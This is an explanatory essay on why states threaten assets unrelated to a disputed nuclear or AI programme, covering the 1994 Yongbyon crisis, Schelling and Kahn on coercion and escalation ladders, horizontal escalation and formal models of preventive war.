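# Threats against unrelated assets in crises over strategic technology programmes

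## Strategic technology programmes and unrelated assets

In the spring of 1994 the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, in North Korea, before the North Koreans could extract about six bombs' worth of plutonium from its fuel. North Korea's threat was against an unrelated target, the South Korean capital, Seoul. A North Korean negotiator had said in March that the city would "turn into a sea of fire".

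William Perry, then the US defence secretary, thought that the strike on North Korea would work. He decided against it, according to the Los Angeles Times interview *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017), because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea and feared a war across the region. Other disputes over a bomb, a missile shield or an AI system can likewise soon spread to involve a city, a shipping lane, an ally or trade.

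A strategic technology programme is an effort, run or backed by a state, to build a technology that rivals expect to shift the balance of power. The definition includes state-backed efforts because private companies build some of these technologies, especially AI. The owner is the state whose programme is in dispute, and the challenger is the state that wants to stop, slow or limit it. An unrelated asset is something of value whose loss would not itself slow the programme. In 1994, North Korea was the owner, the United States was the challenger, and Seoul was the unrelated asset, because shelling the city would not have changed the size of North Korea's plutonium stock.

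### Why the crisis comes before the weapon

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon had hurt nobody by 1994, but Washington worried about what might come later. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defence at the time, listed reasons for concern to the Senate nine years afterwards in *Three Crises with North Korea* (Carter, 2003). He feared that the North would sell plutonium, or that a collapsing regime would lose control of it. Nuclear weapons might also lead the North to think it could scare off South Korea's defenders, and its neighbours might want bombs of their own. These are all guesses about a future in which the programme's owner is stronger or harder to handle. A challenger that believes them has a reason to act while it still can, and an attack made for that reason is a preventive attack.

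*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most mental tasks). One contributor, James Fearon, argues that AGI will not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the attack would be too complex, nobody could test it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear that a rival is close to such a capability could bring on a preventive attack even if the fear is mistaken.

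Such beliefs can easily be wrong, because outsiders see only part of a programme. An American satellite spotted the foundations of the Yongbyon reactor in 1980, according to Brookings (2016). Plutonium is easier to hide than a reactor. North Korea had extracted some in 1989, and Carter testified that nobody outside the country knew how much (perhaps one or two bombs' worth) or where it was. From 1994 inspectors verified a freeze at Yongbyon, but nobody regularly checked the rest of the country, and North Korea later admitted to having a uranium enrichment facility. AI is even harder to monitor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the AGI papers, contrast it with nuclear technology, which occupies a narrow niche and needs plants that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI overlap and often work identically.

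There is also no clear moment when a programme is finished. If a state has enough plutonium for two bombs but has not tested one, it is unclear whether it has the bomb. In 2003 Carter could not say whether North Korea had possessed one or two bombs for the previous fifteen years. AGI does not even have an agreed definition. Sarah Kreps thinks the murky period before AGI is the main danger, because states will misjudge each other in it, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because racing companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Both expect trouble well before anyone has a finished technology. A challenger that wants to threaten a programme before then needs an identifiable step at which to draw a line. In 1994 there was an unusually good one, the removal of fuel rods from a reactor that inspectors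 and satellites knew about, and a challenger may not get one as good again.

### Four degrees of relatedness

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys something regardless of the enemy's wishes, from coercion, which hurts or threatens to hurt until the enemy chooses to give way. Schelling remarked that brute force works even on weeds and floods, whereas coercion needs a victim with something to lose. Wrecking Yongbyon with bombs would have set the programme back whatever North Korea's leaders decided. Harm to an unrelated asset, such as a city, can affect a programme only through a decision by the programme's owner.

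Targets can therefore be ranked by how closely they are tied to the programme:

1. **The programme itself.** This means the reactor, the laboratory, the missile site, or the AI model and the computers that train it. Carter was confident that a strike on Yongbyon would set North Korea back many years.
2. **Its inputs**, such as electric power, chips, ore and scientists. Losing them slows the programme, though sometimes only after a delay. Cyberattack, sabotage and assassination are the methods that the AGI papers list as hard to trace to an attacker, and an assassin who kills a programme's scientists is attacking an input. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, mostly concerns the programme and its inputs.
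3. **The owner's other assets**, such as its ports, banks, army and foreign trade. In March 1994 Washington was considering a request to the UN Security Council for economic sanctions on North Korea. Usborne (1994), in *North Korea 'ready for war'*, reported that Pyongyang had already warned it would treat such a step as an act of war.
4. **The assets of third parties.** South Korea did not own the programme and had not drawn up the plan to bomb it, yet it stood to lose the most. Its defence minister told Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014).

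Unrelated assets are the owner's assets outside the programme and the assets of third parties. When the owner makes the threat, the challenger's cities, forces and trade replace the owner's assets in this definition, since no owner threatens its own programme.

The ranking is less clear in practice, since a power station may feed both an enrichment plant and a city. After North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, some people in Japan and the United States called for an end to the oil shipments North Korea was receiving under the 1994 agreement. Stopping them would have hurt the country without affecting its plutonium. The oil could seem part of the nuclear programme because it formally replaced the energy that the Yongbyon reactor would have produced, but the reactor was an experimental model that, as Carter noted, produced no power for anyone.

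Commercial data centres are a newer case. In July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), reported that the Guards called the attack retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. On that account the data centre was an unrelated asset in a third country. But according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*, Iran also said that the site supported the US military's use of AI, which would make it close to a military installation.

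The military claim has some basis but is unproven. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Amazon's cloud hosts Maven, a US military AI system. But US rules normally keep government and military data inside the United States or on Defense Department bases, and moving it to the Gulf would require special authorisation, according to a legal analysis of earlier strikes reported by Georgia Tech. A data centre that serves both civilians and an army may be a lawful target, depending on what it contributes to military action, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war*. If the disputed programme is itself an AI programme, a data centre full of rented computers might be an unrelated asset, an input to the programme, or the programme itself.

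### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road is using deterrence, because he then only has to wait while the oncoming driver decides whether to crash. To compel a parked car to move, a driver has to come at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision, which takes more nerve and better timing.

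A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and ideally is never carried out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. It also has to specify how much is enough, since a demand to "go back" leaves open how far. Giving in to it is also embarrassing, because a government that closes a working reactor under threat has visibly submitted, while one that never builds a bomb can say it never wanted one. Schelling made the same observation about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, which Moscow could hardly claim it had been about to remove anyway.

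Every threat also needs an assurance, the promise (often unspoken) that the harm will not come if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still is safe. The 1994 threat to Seoul shows how much can hang on this. Usborne's report from the time has the negotiator saying flatly that Seoul will turn into a sea of fire, and complaining in the same breath about the South's demands for full nuclear inspections. In the version that The Korea Times' *How I learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* (2026) gives, the sentence begins "If there is a war". With the "if", it is a deterrent threat and carries its own assurance: no war, no fire. Without it, and next to the complaint about inspections, it sounds more like compellence. (It was not a reply to the bombing plan, in any case. Perry went over that plan with military commanders in mid-June,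 by the account in The Daily Beast, some three months later.)

A more frightening threat can weaken the assurance that a target will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after giving way. The coercer may have other unmet demands, other states with their own grievances may go on punishing the target, and a concession may reveal something that invites another threat. An owner with hidden facilities has reason to worry about the third, since admitting to one site leads others to ask how many more there are. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that whether a target believes an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

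The American policy review that Perry led from 1998 proposed that the United States affirm it had no hostile intent if North Korea verifiably gave up its nuclear and missile programmes. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would use every means of pressure, including some that risked war. Carter, who advised on the review, thought direct talks were necessary because only Washington could pledge that it had no hostile intent.

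### Who threatens whom, and with what

A challenger's threat usually has to compel the owner to stop a programme that is already running, whereas the owner's threat usually only has to deter an attack that has not begun. The owner can also give a credible assurance more easily. Each day without an attack on Yongbyon or the shelling of Seoul confirms that leaving the reactor alone is safe. The challenger has to promise not to make new demands once the reactor is shut, and the owner can only find out afterwards whether it keeps that promise.

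The pattern has exceptions in both directions. The United States first tried deterrence, warning Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba before it found them there, and turned to compellence only after the warning failed. North Korea, as a programme's owner, wanted the South to drop a demand the South had already made. Combining the two directions would still hide important differences, since a state can be bad at stopping other states' programmes and very good at protecting its own.

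Threats usually target one of four things. The oldest is territory and forces. In 1962 the Soviets tried to link their missiles in Cuba to the American ones in Turkey, and Schelling thought that only the risk of the crisis spreading further kept them from putting pressure on the missiles in Turkey. The second is trade and money, including sanctions and the oil shipments of 1998. The third is alliance commitments, which only an ally can threaten to withdraw. In June 1945, in a quarrel unrelated to technology, French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left, and Schelling records that the message "brought results". The fourth is people, as in Seoul, and Schelling described hostages as "the power to hurt in its purest form".

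Schelling asked why it should matter which of these a state threatens, so long as it states its condition clearly. If Moscow wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, for example, it could harass the airline's Pacific routes and announce that the harassment would end when the Berlin flights did. States can declare such connections whenever they like, but the other side may not believe them or give way. Threats in general have a poor record, and Pauly puts the success rate of American ones at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. Pauly also finds at least twenty-one cases in which states threatened sanctions or force to enforce the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

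The question is when a threat against an unrelated asset stops a programme, when it protects one, and when it only gives the two sides more to fight about. There are theoretical reasons to expect each outcome. Historical cases show what governments did, but often not why, because much of the record is still secret. Datasets of past threats allow comparison across many crises, with less detail on each. War games and survey experiments can vary one thing at a time, but nothing real is at stake. Much of the writing on AI programmes consists of forecasts based heavily on the nuclear cases.

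## How a dispute climbs an escalation ladder

The 1994 dispute over North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site spread from inspections to sanctions and then to a plan for an air strike. Strategists picture such a sequence as an escalation ladder, a ranked list of steps by which a conflict can intensify or widen. The best-known ladder is in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

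### Kahn's forty-four rungs

In 1960 Kahn wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. The Cuban missile crisis then suggested, by Prospect's account, that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on. Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs for a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. Six thresholds, which both sides recognise and hesitate to cross, divide the rungs into seven groups.

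| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Examples | Line a state crosses to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | None (the ladder starts here) |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Shows of force, legal harassment, covert violence | Rocking the boat at all |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Broken diplomatic relations, large conventional war, worldwide blockade | Leaders begin to believe that nuclear war could happen |
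| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Limited nuclear strikes in a local war | Open, deliberate nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A strike on an empty desert, a dam or an evacuated city | The enemy's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | All-out war |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading city for city, spasm war | Deliberate attacks on cities |

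Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three colleagues point out in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, that more than half of the rungs involve nuclear weapons and few involve only conventional force. Most events in a dispute over a programme belong on the lowest twenty rungs.

Kahn named three ways a state can escalate. It can intensify the conflict, widen its area, or "compound" the escalation. The RAND team takes compounding to mean doing the first two together. Kahn is more specific in his description of rung 13, "large compound escalation", in which the state retaliates "in a completely different theater" when the main crisis is already fairly intense (text reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*).

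Bombing a disputed reactor and then bombing it again with larger bombs increases the intensity of a dispute. Threatening an unrelated asset widens the area of the dispute or compounds it. Shelling Seoul over a reactor in North Korea would have widened the area, while attacking the reactor owner's ships in another ocean would compound the dispute.

Unrelated assets appear on several rungs of Kahn's ladder. On rung 4, a state may use issue linkage, making the outcome of one dispute depend on conduct in another, so that its opponent doubts it will back down. On rung 8, a state uses more or less illegal violence, often covertly, against the opponent "or his allies and friends". On rung 13, it escalates in a second theatre. Kahn thought the attraction of this move was that a state could reach a high overall level of escalation while keeping each act relatively low on the ladder, but he warned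 that it may be especially escalatory if the second theatre is sensitive or vital. Rung 20 is a worldwide embargo or blockade, which Kahn ranked above a large conventional war because it continues day after day.

### Lines that both sides can see

Enemies can seldom negotiate limits to their fighting. Schelling argues in *Arms and Influence* that they observe some limits anyway because certain lines are conspicuous. Each side can pick out a river, a border or a type of weapon and expect the other to pick out the same one. "No nuclear weapons" works better as a limit than "only a few small ones", which leaves open how many and how small.

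Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* includes a passage in which Schelling uses the Korean War as his main example of a restrained war. The Americans did not bomb across the Yalu river into China or use nuclear weapons. Their enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital area around Pusan, and they fired on American ships at sea only from the shore.

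Whether an act crosses a recognised threshold can matter more than how much damage it does. The first great fire raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and destruction than the bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. American submarines sank Japan's merchant ships until its economy collapsed, but according to the RAND study, no single action in that campaign fundamentally changed the terms of the war. A state could gradually cut off an owner's trade in the same way without crossing an obvious threshold.

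Kahn considered the line between using and not using nuclear weapons the clearest of all, "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion". In the excerpts that the Hudson Institute collected, he also predicted that two or three uses would badly weaken that line, and warned that broken conventions can seldom be restored.

Disputes over strategic technology programmes tend to have vague red lines, which can be crossed in small steps. Schelling illustrated these "salami tactics" with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth an argument. Becker's *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts* describes governments that do the same, gradually raising the level and scope of force to disguise what they are doing, and uses North Korea's nuclear programme as one of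 its cases.

Schelling also thought that a reprisal is easier to understand when it is connected to the offence. In August 1964, after a reported attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats on American destroyers, American aircraft bombed the torpedo boats' bases. Hanoi could tell from the target what the raid was for. Schelling described a reprisal as an action that a state had been withholding and could have continued to withhold if the other side had kept the bargain. A reprisal that matches the offence therefore shows which bargain it is meant to restore.

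A state that attacks an unrelated asset gives up the advantage of a target that makes the reason for the attack clear. If a country's ferry booking system stops working and nobody announces why, its government cannot tell whether the cause is a dispute over an AI laboratory, a dispute over fishing or a criminal gang.

### Directions and causes

The RAND researchers define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. One side's opinion is enough. (The US Air Force commissioned the study after a 2004 war game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised players and controllers alike.)

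Escalation can be vertical, horizontal or political. Vertical escalation means more intensity, such as a new type of weapon or a new category of target. Horizontal escalation means a larger area. Political escalation means more extreme aims, or looser rules about such things as protecting civilians. For disputes over programmes, it makes sense to draw the boundary between vertical and horizontal escalation a little differently. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, counts moves into other domains, places and times as horizontal. A cyberattack on the programme owner's banks would bring a new target into the dispute, even if the banks were in the same city as the disputed laboratory. In this broader sense, horizontal escalation widens a contest to new places, targets or parties, and vertical escalation is the use of greater force or a more destructive weapon in the same contest.

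The three directions of escalation often overlap. A blockade of an enemy's homeland during a regional war, for example, might count as all three. The RAND researchers found it more useful to ask how escalation comes about than which direction it takes.

Some escalation is deliberate. In 1991, under constant bombing from an American-led coalition, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, which was not in the coalition, hoping to improve its position by widening the war. Israel stayed out. Deliberate escalation turned out worse for Germany in the First World War, when it let its submarines sink ships without restriction. Britain kept fighting, and the United States entered the war against Germany much sooner than Berlin had expected.

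Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not realise that it is crossing a line. As UN forces advanced through North Korea in 1950, their leaders considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. China did intervene, and the war went on for two more years. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. Escalation can also be accidental, as when a crew bombs the wrong building or strays over a border without meaning to.

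These causes call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a government from crossing a line it does not see. The RAND study recommends stating one's own thresholds openly and using intelligence to work out the enemy's. The enemy's thresholds are harder to work out when the threatened asset is unrelated to the dispute. A challenger may see shutting a port as a mild substitute for bombing a laboratory, while the port's owner sees it as an attack on its people.

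### Joining a ladder partway up

On Kahn's escalation ladder, two powers start from ordinary disagreement and work upwards. Rivals in a dispute over a technology usually also have older disputes over a border, an island or an ally. They already have sanctions lists, war plans and forces in position for those disputes, so a new one can start partway up an existing ladder.

In 1980, Pentagon staff were worried that the Soviet Union might invade Iran. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) describes the top-secret paper in which they assessed ten ways of responding elsewhere, including striking Cuba, blockading ports and arming rebels in countries allied with Moscow. The crisis did not involve a technology programme, but the same options could have served in a dispute over one.

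Ready-made plans can also widen a conflict against a government's wishes. In July 1914 Germany's diplomats tried to keep Britain out of the coming war, but the German army's inflexible mobilisation plan required it to seize the Belgian transport hub of Liège, and Britain had a treaty commitment to defend Belgium. More recently, the RAND study found that both American and Chinese military doctrine stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to account for how an enemy might react in a limited war.

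Suppose that a nuclear-armed state, the owner, is training an AI system that a nuclear-armed rival, the challenger, expects to tip the balance of power. The two have an older quarrel about an island, which the challenger claims and an ally of the owner governs. The ladder in the MAIM proposal deals mostly with attacks on AI projects themselves, but in this example everyone leaves the AI project alone:

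1. The challenger announces that it will renew a trade treaty only if the owner pauses the training. It has harmed nothing yet. The threshold it has crossed is the one between a quarrel about a single programme and a quarrel about relations in general.
2. The challenger stops importing the owner's cars, using a sanctions list that it drew up years ago over the island. The owner's carmakers lose money. This crosses from words to harm, though the harm is still legal.
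3. Hackers shut down the cargo system of the owner's largest port for four days, and the challenger denies involvement. The threshold is the one between lawful pressure and illegal attack.
4. The owner makes a threat of its own, to protect the programme. It warns that any attack on its data centres will cost the challenger the shipping lane that carries most of its oil, and sends warships there. The ships hit nothing, but armed forces have now entered the dispute.
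5. The challenger blockades the island, following a plan that its navy has rehearsed every summer. The islanders run short of fuel. They are a third party, and the owner has a treaty obligation to defend them.
6. The owner's navy tries to break the blockade. In a week of fighting each side loses ships and several hundred sailors, which crosses the line into open war between the two states. Nuclear use and attacks on the homelands still lie ahead.

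At step 5 the challenger responded to the AI programme with a blockade it had already prepared for the quarrel over the island. After step 6, stopping the training might no longer end the fighting, because the island and the dead sailors would still be reasons to fight. The challenger would then find it much harder to give a believable assurance.

### The case against horizontal escalation

Horizontal escalation appeals to governments because it lets them choose where to confront an adversary. A 2019 commentary in The Japan Times describes it as attacking the adversary's weaknesses elsewhere to avoid its strengths where the fighting began. The author finds the idea alluring but doubts it would work.

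The Pentagon staff who wrote the 1980 paper were divided. Some believed that nobody could defend Iran directly and accepted horizontal escalation as a risky alternative to surrendering the country or using nuclear weapons. Walter Slocombe, a senior policy official, objected that the feasible options, like striking Cuba, were too minor to change Soviet behaviour, and that the United States could not rely on more consequential ones, like a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union. Reagan administration officials still argued publicly that after a Soviet attack in the Persian Gulf the United States should be able to hit back in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia.

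Joshua Epstein criticised horizontal escalation in a 1983 article, "Horizontal Escalation: Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme". As Fitzsimmons summarises it, Epstein considered whether an attack elsewhere might punish the enemy, seize something to bargain with, seize something as compensation, or tie down the enemy's forces. How much pressure such an attack exerts depends on how much the enemy values the target. Moscow could tolerate losing most of the easy targets, and attacking the valuable ones carried the greatest risk of a wider war. In peacetime, outsiders could only guess how much the Kremlin valued each target, and war would change those priorities. Attacks elsewhere would also use up forces that the main front needed. Epstein concluded that the strategy was neither clear nor credible.

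Fitzsimmons tested the idea again in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The scenario was a Russian seizure of territory in the Baltic states, and there were four possible responses:

- **Striking Russian forces in Syria** would have been cheap and fairly safe, but a few thousand troops there mattered little beside a gamble on the Baltics.
- **Stopping Russian shipping** would have hurt a government that drew over a third of its budget revenue from oil and gas. But economic pressure works slowly, and a Baltic war would already have cut off much of that trade.
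- **Striking bases in Russia's Far East** would have hit Russian soil, possibly for the first time in the war, and used up missiles that the United States needed to deter China.
- **Seizing Crimea** had the best chance of changing Moscow's mind. It was also the likeliest to provoke a nuclear response, and about as difficult as the direct counterattack it would replace.

The value of a target and the danger of hitting it rise together. Fitzsimmons adds that states will consider such risky moves only when the stakes are high, which is when the enemy is most willing to endure punishment.

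Fitzsimmons does see some uses for the strategy, mostly as a threat. Russian leaders could not be sure that NATO would reject a horizontal response, so visible planning for one might make them hesitate before they invaded. After an invasion, an attack elsewhere could show that NATO was willing to accept losses, making its threat of a counterattack more believable. It is also unfair to compare the risks of horizontal escalation with those of doing nothing, since the real alternative might be a direct attack on the Russian army.

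These arguments were about invasions, but most of them also apply to technology programmes. To stop a programme, a challenger has to find something the owner values more, and an owner that thinks its survival depends on the technology may value nothing more. Delay is at least as serious a problem. According to a commentary that WestExec quotes, an invader can dig in while economic pressure takes effect. A programme's owner can likewise keep building. A modest threat might still be enough if the owner cares less about the technology.

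The owner is better placed to use horizontal threats because it usually only has to deter, which is the purpose for which Fitzsimmons thinks such threats are most useful. It can also benefit from the challenger's uncertainty. In 1994, Perry had to take into account that North Korea might shell Seoul, even though he could not be sure it would.

### Where the ladder misleads

Kahn wrote that there were many paths between a small crisis and an all-out war, and that none was inevitable. He did not expect anyone to climb every rung. He also compared escalation to a department store lift, which can pass a floor without stopping. The store has seven floors, each with its own options.

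The six steps in the imagined dispute do not follow Kahn's order. The first four resemble his rungs 4, 7, 8 and 5, because he ranked a show of force below legal harassment and covert violence. The blockade and the naval war are also reversed, if a blockade of one island ranks as high as the worldwide one he had in mind.

Two rivals may also disagree about the order of the rungs. North Vietnam used neutral Laos and Cambodia for its operations long before American forces launched major ones there, yet many people, including Americans, saw only the American operations as a significant escalation. The RAND researchers doubt there is a general answer to whether shelling a city with ordinary explosives is worse than using poison gas on soldiers, or whether trying to kill a country's leader is worse than gravely insulting its religion. Newer weapons make ranking harder. In *Evaluating Escalation*,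 Lin-Greenberg (2023) argues that research has paid too little attention to how states rank different means of force, such as drones and cyberattacks, against one another.

Sometimes a government has not decided where an attack would rank on its escalation ladder. The RAND study observes that American leaders could not say how they would respond to the destruction of their satellites until it happened. The same is probably true of an attack on a commercial data centre that trains AI.

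Climbing a ladder also takes effort, and the RAND researchers object that nobody can fall up one. They prefer the image of crossing a steep mountainside, where the worst outcome is at the bottom and a slip takes you towards it. They liken Europe's leaders in July 1914 to people making that crossing at night in the rain. Kahn was more confident that calculation would hold people back. *The Concept of Escalation* (Kahn, 1970) argues that the main deterrent to escalating is the fear that the other side will react, or overreact. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that this kind of theory relies heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once nuclear weapons had been used.

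Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), who study international crises, see some indication that the early stages are the most volatile, because often neither side yet understands the other's red lines. It is therefore doubtful that danger grows with each step up the ladder. If so, the hacked port at step 3 of the imagined dispute would be a more dangerous moment than its place on the list suggests.

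## Why a state would threaten something other than the programme

In the imagined dispute over an AI system, the challenger targeted trade, a port and an island, but not the AI project itself. It acted because it feared how the owner would behave once the system was finished. The same fear makes threats against targets outside the project harder to use well.

### A promise the owner cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states divide 100 units of something every year. The challenger would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units a year by fighting. Fighting is then worth 70 a year to the challenger and 10 to the owner, and any peaceful split that gives the challenger between 70 and 90 leaves both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist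 explanations for war*, showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions and gave essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to make a believable promise about the future.

The inability to make such a promise is called a commitment problem. A deal fails because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it. A technology programme can easily create this problem. Suppose the owner's programme will make it as strong as the challenger next year. From then on, a war would be worth only 40 units a year to the challenger, and the owner would never concede more than 60. If the challenger fights now, it secures 70 a year, or 700 over ten years. If it waits, it can get all 100 units this year but at most 60 in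 each of the next nine, or 640 in total. The owner would gladly promise 70 a year for the whole decade, because it would keep 30 a year, while a war would leave it with 10. But by next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, so the challenger attacks while it is still stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause a war. If the owner gained only a little strength each year, it could compensate the challenger out of that year's share. If the jump is big enough, the owner is certain to want to break its word afterwards, so the challenger fights to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance". Powell traced the same mechanism in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power. A reactor or a cluster of AI chips fits that description, since a challenger that gives way over it will be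 weaker in the next negotiation.

*War as a Commitment Problem* describes another motive for attack. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so a state may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper. A challenger that relies on sanctions or warships off a rival's coast has to pay for them as long as the programme could restart.

### What the challenger can see

The arithmetic above assumes that the challenger knows a shift in power is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, the owner secretly decides whether to invest in a programme that will strengthen it in the next period. The challenger may miss a programme but never detects one that doesn't exist. The challenger then offers a deal or attacks, and an attack ends the programme before it strengthens the owner. The political scientist David Lake, in a reply on the blog Duck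 of Minerva, called the delay between investment and strength the model's key innovation, because it gives the challenger time to launch a preventive war.

Let G be what a finished programme would gain the owner at the challenger's expense, k the programme's cost, and d the chance of detection. If G is greater than the cost of a war, the challenger will attack any programme it detects. The owner then has no reason to start one as long as

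(1 − d) × G ≤ k

The owner has no reason to build if the gain from the programme, multiplied by the chance of avoiding detection, does not exceed the programme's cost. Otherwise, war becomes possible even if the owner has built nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain (G) is 30, the cost (k) is 6 and a war would destroy 20. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the owner builds four times out of five, and the challenger, expecting this, often attacks without evidence. The chance of war is 76 percent, and about one war in six strikes an owner that had no programme. Raising the chance of detection to 70 percent lowers the chance of war only to 74 percent, although mistaken wars fall to 6 percent of all wars. At 80 percent, the owner never builds and there is no war.

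In the model of Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, the challenger knows that the owner wants the bomb but not how far it has got. The programme has to pass two stages, each of which takes an unpredictable time. In each period the challenger either learns the true stage or learns nothing. Without a deal, it tolerates a programme that it believes to be at an early stage. If it learns that the programme has reached the last stage, it attacks when

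λδ/(1 − δ) × (S − C) > 1 − W

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in the current period, and δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. S is the share of the disputed stakes that the weapon would shift to the owner, C is the two sides' combined cost of war, and W is the share the challenger can expect from fighting now. The left side is the lasting loss that an attack would avert. The right side is the most the challenger could give up by fighting instead of waiting, since an owner that expects to be strong soon may concede a lot in the meantime. With δ = 0.9, S = 0.3, C = 0.1 and W = 0.85, the right side is 0.15. The challenger therefore attacks a programme with a 10 percent chance of success each year, for which the left side is 0.18, and tolerates one with a 5 percent chance, for which it is 0.09.

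A lack of news about the programme can also lead to war. Bas and Coe derive how the challenger's suspicion grows as it continues to learn nothing. In one example, the owner has a 30 percent chance each year of passing the first stage and a 10 percent chance of passing the second. By their formula, the probability that it has secretly reached the second stage is then 28 percent after one year without news, 77 percent after five and 94 percent after ten. The challenger may eventually attack on suspicion alone, and then discover that the programme was stuck in the first stage.

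Whether such a dispute ends in war therefore depends heavily on how lucky the engineers and spies are. Slowing a programme or watching it better can also backfire, because a challenger that feels less urgency waits longer and gives the programme more time to succeed.

These models may overstate the likelihood of war. States can only estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. *Peaceful Uncertainty* builds such estimates into a model of war and finds that earlier models predict war too often. This correction probably matters more for AI than for the atomic bomb, because everyone had seen the bomb's effects by the end of 1945.

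### Why the programme may be a poor target

In both models an attack stops the programme, at least for a while, but a real challenger may not know where to aim. If the owner has buried its main site, ordinary bombs may not reach it. If the owner has spread the work over a dozen sites, destroying nine of them may only warn it to move the other three. Karl Mueller, in the papers on artificial general intelligence that Kreps and colleagues published, lists hardening, concealment and resilience as ways an owner can make an attack look unlikely to succeed.

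The owner may also rebuild. In a longer version of their model, Debs and Monteiro assume that a strike stops a programme for a fixed number of periods. If each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the coming shift in power must be about 3.6 times as large to justify a strike that delays the programme by one year as to justify one that delays it by ten.

Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Bombs can wreck a centrifuge hall, but the engineers who built it still know how to build another. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a copy can survive the loss of the data centre that produced it. The chips are more vulnerable because they are scarce, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. A strike might even persuade an undecided government that it needs the technology.

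### What makes another target attractive

Many of an owner's most valuable assets are exposed because they are useful only while outsiders can reach them. Ships must be able to reach a port, for example, and a shipping lane cannot be buried. The challenger can find such assets without spies. It can also choose something the owner's leaders would hate to lose, such as the export trade that pays for their army, though it may misjudge how much they care.

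A challenger can also inflict this kind of harm gradually. It can put a 5 percent tariff on the owner's cars, raise it to 10 percent after a month, and remove it if the owner gives way. Bombing a laboratory is hard to do gradually because the owner will move whatever is left after the first raid, and the challenger can't offer to undo the damage. Only harm that has not yet happened can persuade, so a challenger that sinks the owner's whole merchant fleet on the first day can no longer use that threat.

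The challenger may also have more power over its rival's other assets than over the programme. A country with a large navy and few spies can stop a rival's tankers more easily than it can find a hidden enrichment plant. A country that buys a third of its rival's exports can do harm without using force by halting its purchases, although it will lose the goods.

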